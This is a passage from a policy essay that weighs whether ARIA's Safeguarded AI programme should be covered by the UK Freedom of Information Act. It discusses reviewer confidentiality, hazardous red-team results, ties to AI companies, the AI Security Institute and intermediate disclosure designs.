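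Another consideration is that the programme director needs candid advice from ARIA's outside reviewers. They score bids and discuss them with the director under confidentiality agreements, but none of them can accept or reject a bid, according to ARIA's description of the process for the £18 million grant. Removing reviewers' names might not protect them, because the mathematics behind Safeguarded AI is a small field and colleagues could often guess who had written a review.

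Other funders operate with less secrecy. UKRI's *Review usability* guidance warns reviewers that applicants will see their comments in most competitions. The Australian Research Council's *Applicant Feedback* scheme gives losing applicants the detailed assessors' scores and assessments while keeping the assessors anonymous. These examples show that reviewers will accept applicants reading their views, but not that they would be equally frank if anyone could read them, so this argument still partly holds.

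The best reason for secrecy is that some results are dangerous. One possible target for the blue teams is SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to remote computers. If the red team broke a new version that companies had started to use, attackers could use its report as instructions. Some results will also be commercially sensitive. Ilan Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about a project in which the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca are studying how AI could safely control medicine manufacturing.

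Yet ARIA also needs the exclusion least here, because the FOI Act's exemptions would cover most of this material, and the Act often lets a body refuse even to confirm that it holds something. A defender of the exclusion could reply that the Commissioner's staff are not security experts and that nobody can take back a mistaken release. Both points are true, but ARIA would not have to release anything while it appealed, and a minister could sign a national security certificate.

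### Reasons to let people ask

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. If the specification omits a way of attacking the system, the proof can be correct and the system still unsafe. Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People therefore have to read the specifications and assumptions carefully, and outsiders may notice what the writers missed.

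ARIA agrees, and requires the blue teams to publish all their specifications and proofs because trust depends on "the ability of third parties to inspect the claims and their evidence". It also makes the toolkit open source by default. For checking a proof, this openness is far better than a right to request information and wait 20 working days for a reply. It is also a good answer to the claim that ARIA's safety research must be unaccountable without the FOI Act.

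The publication rule doesn't mention the red team's reports, however. ARIA wants the reports to be clear enough to serve as "a credible external record", but their immediate readers are the blue teams and ARIA's staff. Suppose the red team breaks six systems and fails to break five. If ARIA publicises only the five, people will overestimate how well the method works. If freedom-of-information law covered ARIA, a requester could ask for the number of successful attacks without asking how to carry them out.

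Another concern is that public money could help AI companies build more capable AI. While planning the £18 million strand, ARIA invited "established AI labs" to express an interest in setting up the new organisation. Dalrymple later said that the toolkit could be "invaluable" to leading AI companies, which want hard problems for training their next models. Training on such problems may also make the models better at proving software safe.

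There are personal links too. Google DeepMind is an unpaid activation partner, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, advises ARIA. Max Jaderberg, the chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, which has the same parent company, joined ARIA's board in 2025. Matt Clifford resigned as chair after taking a job at Anthropic. (According to ARIA's annual report, ministers had reappointed him in 2025–26, so they renewed his term before officials learned of that job.)

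ARIA tells applicants that its board members and advisers take no part in research funding decisions and can't see proposals, which is a sensible safeguard against the most obvious danger. But they could still influence what ARIA expects to happen in AI, and ARIA dropped the £18 million strand because it expected the companies to develop the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple based that forecast partly on public measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so it doesn't need a sinister explanation. Outsiders still can't find out what the companies told ARIA privately.

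ARIA could answer that companies will share more if their letters stay private, and that this benefits a safety programme. That argument is plausible for technical plans, but much less convincing for the dates of meetings, the terms of a partnership or a company's attempts to influence what ARIA funds.

### Five records under two sets of rules

The table applies these arguments to five records that might exist in Safeguarded AI. It leaves out environmental information. The third and fourth columns are predictions.

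| Record | What a requester can get now | What the FOI Act would probably release | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A losing bid for the £18 million grant | Nothing from ARIA, which keeps bids confidential | The number of bids and perhaps the bidders' names, but not unpublished research plans | Information supplied in confidence (section 41); commercial interests (section 43) |
| Outside reviewers' advice on a bid | Usually nothing, although applicants may have a right to comments about themselves under data protection law | Possibly scores and some anonymised comments, most likely on winning bids | Frank advice (section 36); confidence (section 41); personal data (section 40) |
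| The reason for ending the £18 million strand | ARIA's published explanation | Any paper or email recording the decision, and the costs, with some advice removed | Frank advice (section 36) |
| Correspondence with an AI company | Nothing from ARIA, unless it chooses to publish; a department may hold copies | Dates, subjects and some of the contents, with technical and commercial details removed | Commercial interests (section 43); confidence (section 41); frank advice (section 36) |
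| A hazardous result, such as a working attack on software in use | Only what ARIA or the research team publishes | Almost nothing while the danger lasts | National security (section 24); crime prevention (section 31); health and safety (section 38) |

The FOI Act would do little to help someone read a rival's bid, but it might help losing applicants find out why they lost. ARIA does not give them feedback, though for one set of small climate grants it commented on the applications as a whole in *Scoping Our Planet seeds general feedback* (2024). It said, for example, that applicants should have explained why other funders' schemes didn't suit them. A funder subject to the Act has to be more careful about what it promises. In its *Freedom of Information* notice, the Arts Council of Wales warns applicants that it may have to release their documents and its assessment, except for anything covered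 by an exemption.

The entry on reviewers is the least certain, as the long dispute between Dr Kirkham and UKRI over two of the same exemptions suggests.

A request about the cancelled strand might also reveal little about the decision to cancel it. The FOI Act covers only recorded information, and Dalrymple's account suggests that ARIA made the decision in a conversation and a call. ARIA normally produces a written case for the bids a director wants to fund, but Dalrymple stopped before choosing any. The most useful disclosures might be simple facts, such as the number of applicants and the cost of the preparatory phase.

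The Act would probably affect correspondence with AI companies most, and hazardous results least. ARIA now publishes little about that correspondence, but hazardous results are the most persuasive reason for secrecy.

### The AI Security Institute

The government already has an AI safety research body that is subject to the FOI Act. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before companies release them. In September 2025 Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Institute had more than 80 machine-learning researchers inside DSIT. The Act doesn't name the Institute, but it covers every government department, and the Institute is part of DSIT.

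The Institute probably holds more hazardous and commercially sensitive material than Safeguarded AI does. Companies have given it access to unreleased models even though the FOI Act covers it. This weakens the claim that companies will deal openly with a public body only if it is outside the Act, although they may have stronger reasons to cooperate with a department than with ARIA.

Coverage by the Act doesn't guarantee that requesters learn much. The Institute can rely on the exemption for policy formulation, which ARIA could not use, and on an absolute exemption for information from or relating to the intelligence agencies. A department could comply fully with the Act and still refuse most questions about its tests of AI models. Finding out whether the Act makes this kind of work more open in practice would require comparing the department's replies about the Institute with what ARIA publishes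 voluntarily. The Institute can also presumably use the department's information staff, whereas ARIA would need its own.

ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with the Institute in July 2025, according to its annual report. Anyone can ask the Institute's department for that agreement, and for anything else ARIA has sent to the Institute, subject to the exemptions. ARIA was evidently willing to work with a partner whose files are open to requests.

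### Designs between exclusion and full coverage

Ministers could list ARIA under the FOI Act for only some of its information, as Parliament did with the BBC. In a 2012 case about an internal report on the BBC's Middle East coverage, the Supreme Court held that information the BBC holds for journalism is outside the Act even if the BBC also holds it for other purposes. If ministers left out everything ARIA holds for research, a court could use the same reasoning to exclude information about the cancelled grant, the partnership with DeepMind and most other things people would want to ask about.

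A narrower exception, for unpublished proposals and research results, would avoid that problem. It would protect little that the exemptions don't already cover, but it would give applicants more certainty and spare ARIA some arguments about the public interest. This design fits the five records better than any other that stops short of full coverage.

Parliament could instead require ARIA to publish certain facts. For Safeguarded AI, these might include the cost of each strand it ends and its reason for ending it, its meetings with AI companies, and the number of successful red-team attacks. Departments already publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. The work would be predictable, and scientists would know in advance what would be published. ARIA could also start doing this voluntarily.

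The weakness of a publication duty is that its list contains only what its drafters thought of. Someone writing one for ARIA in 2021 might well have left out meetings with AI companies. ARIA could also satisfy a duty to give reasons with one vague sentence. A publication duty would work better alongside a right to request information than in place of one.

Delayed release would address the worry about candour more directly. ARIA could publish its decision papers and anonymised reviews two years after a programme ends, or late 2029 for Safeguarded AI. By then most bids would have lost their commercial value, though someone would still have to remove anything hazardous. Waiting two years would be much better than the current system, in which public records normally go to the National Archives after about 20 years.

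But AI changes too quickly for this to be enough on its own. Less than two years after Dalrymple published his thesis, ARIA had abandoned an important part of it. Papers that came out in 2029 would help historians and perhaps other funders, but they would come too late to help anyone question how ARIA was spending the £59 million or challenge a conflict of interest.

A fixed review date could go with any of these designs, but it would be most useful with Viscount Stansgate's suggestion of including ARIA first. If ministers kept the exclusion and reviewed it later, they would have much less evidence, because nobody can count the requests people would have made. A trial would show how many requests arrived, how long they took to answer and whether directors became more cautious.

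Such a trial would be easier to interpret if it began when ARIA's next programme directors start, which ARIA says will be in May 2027. A reviewer could then compare the programmes they design under the FOI Act with those the first two groups designed under the exclusion. The comparison would be rough, since the groups will differ in other ways. Before the trial began, ARIA would also have to start recording the hours it spends on requests, or the reviewer would have no baseline.
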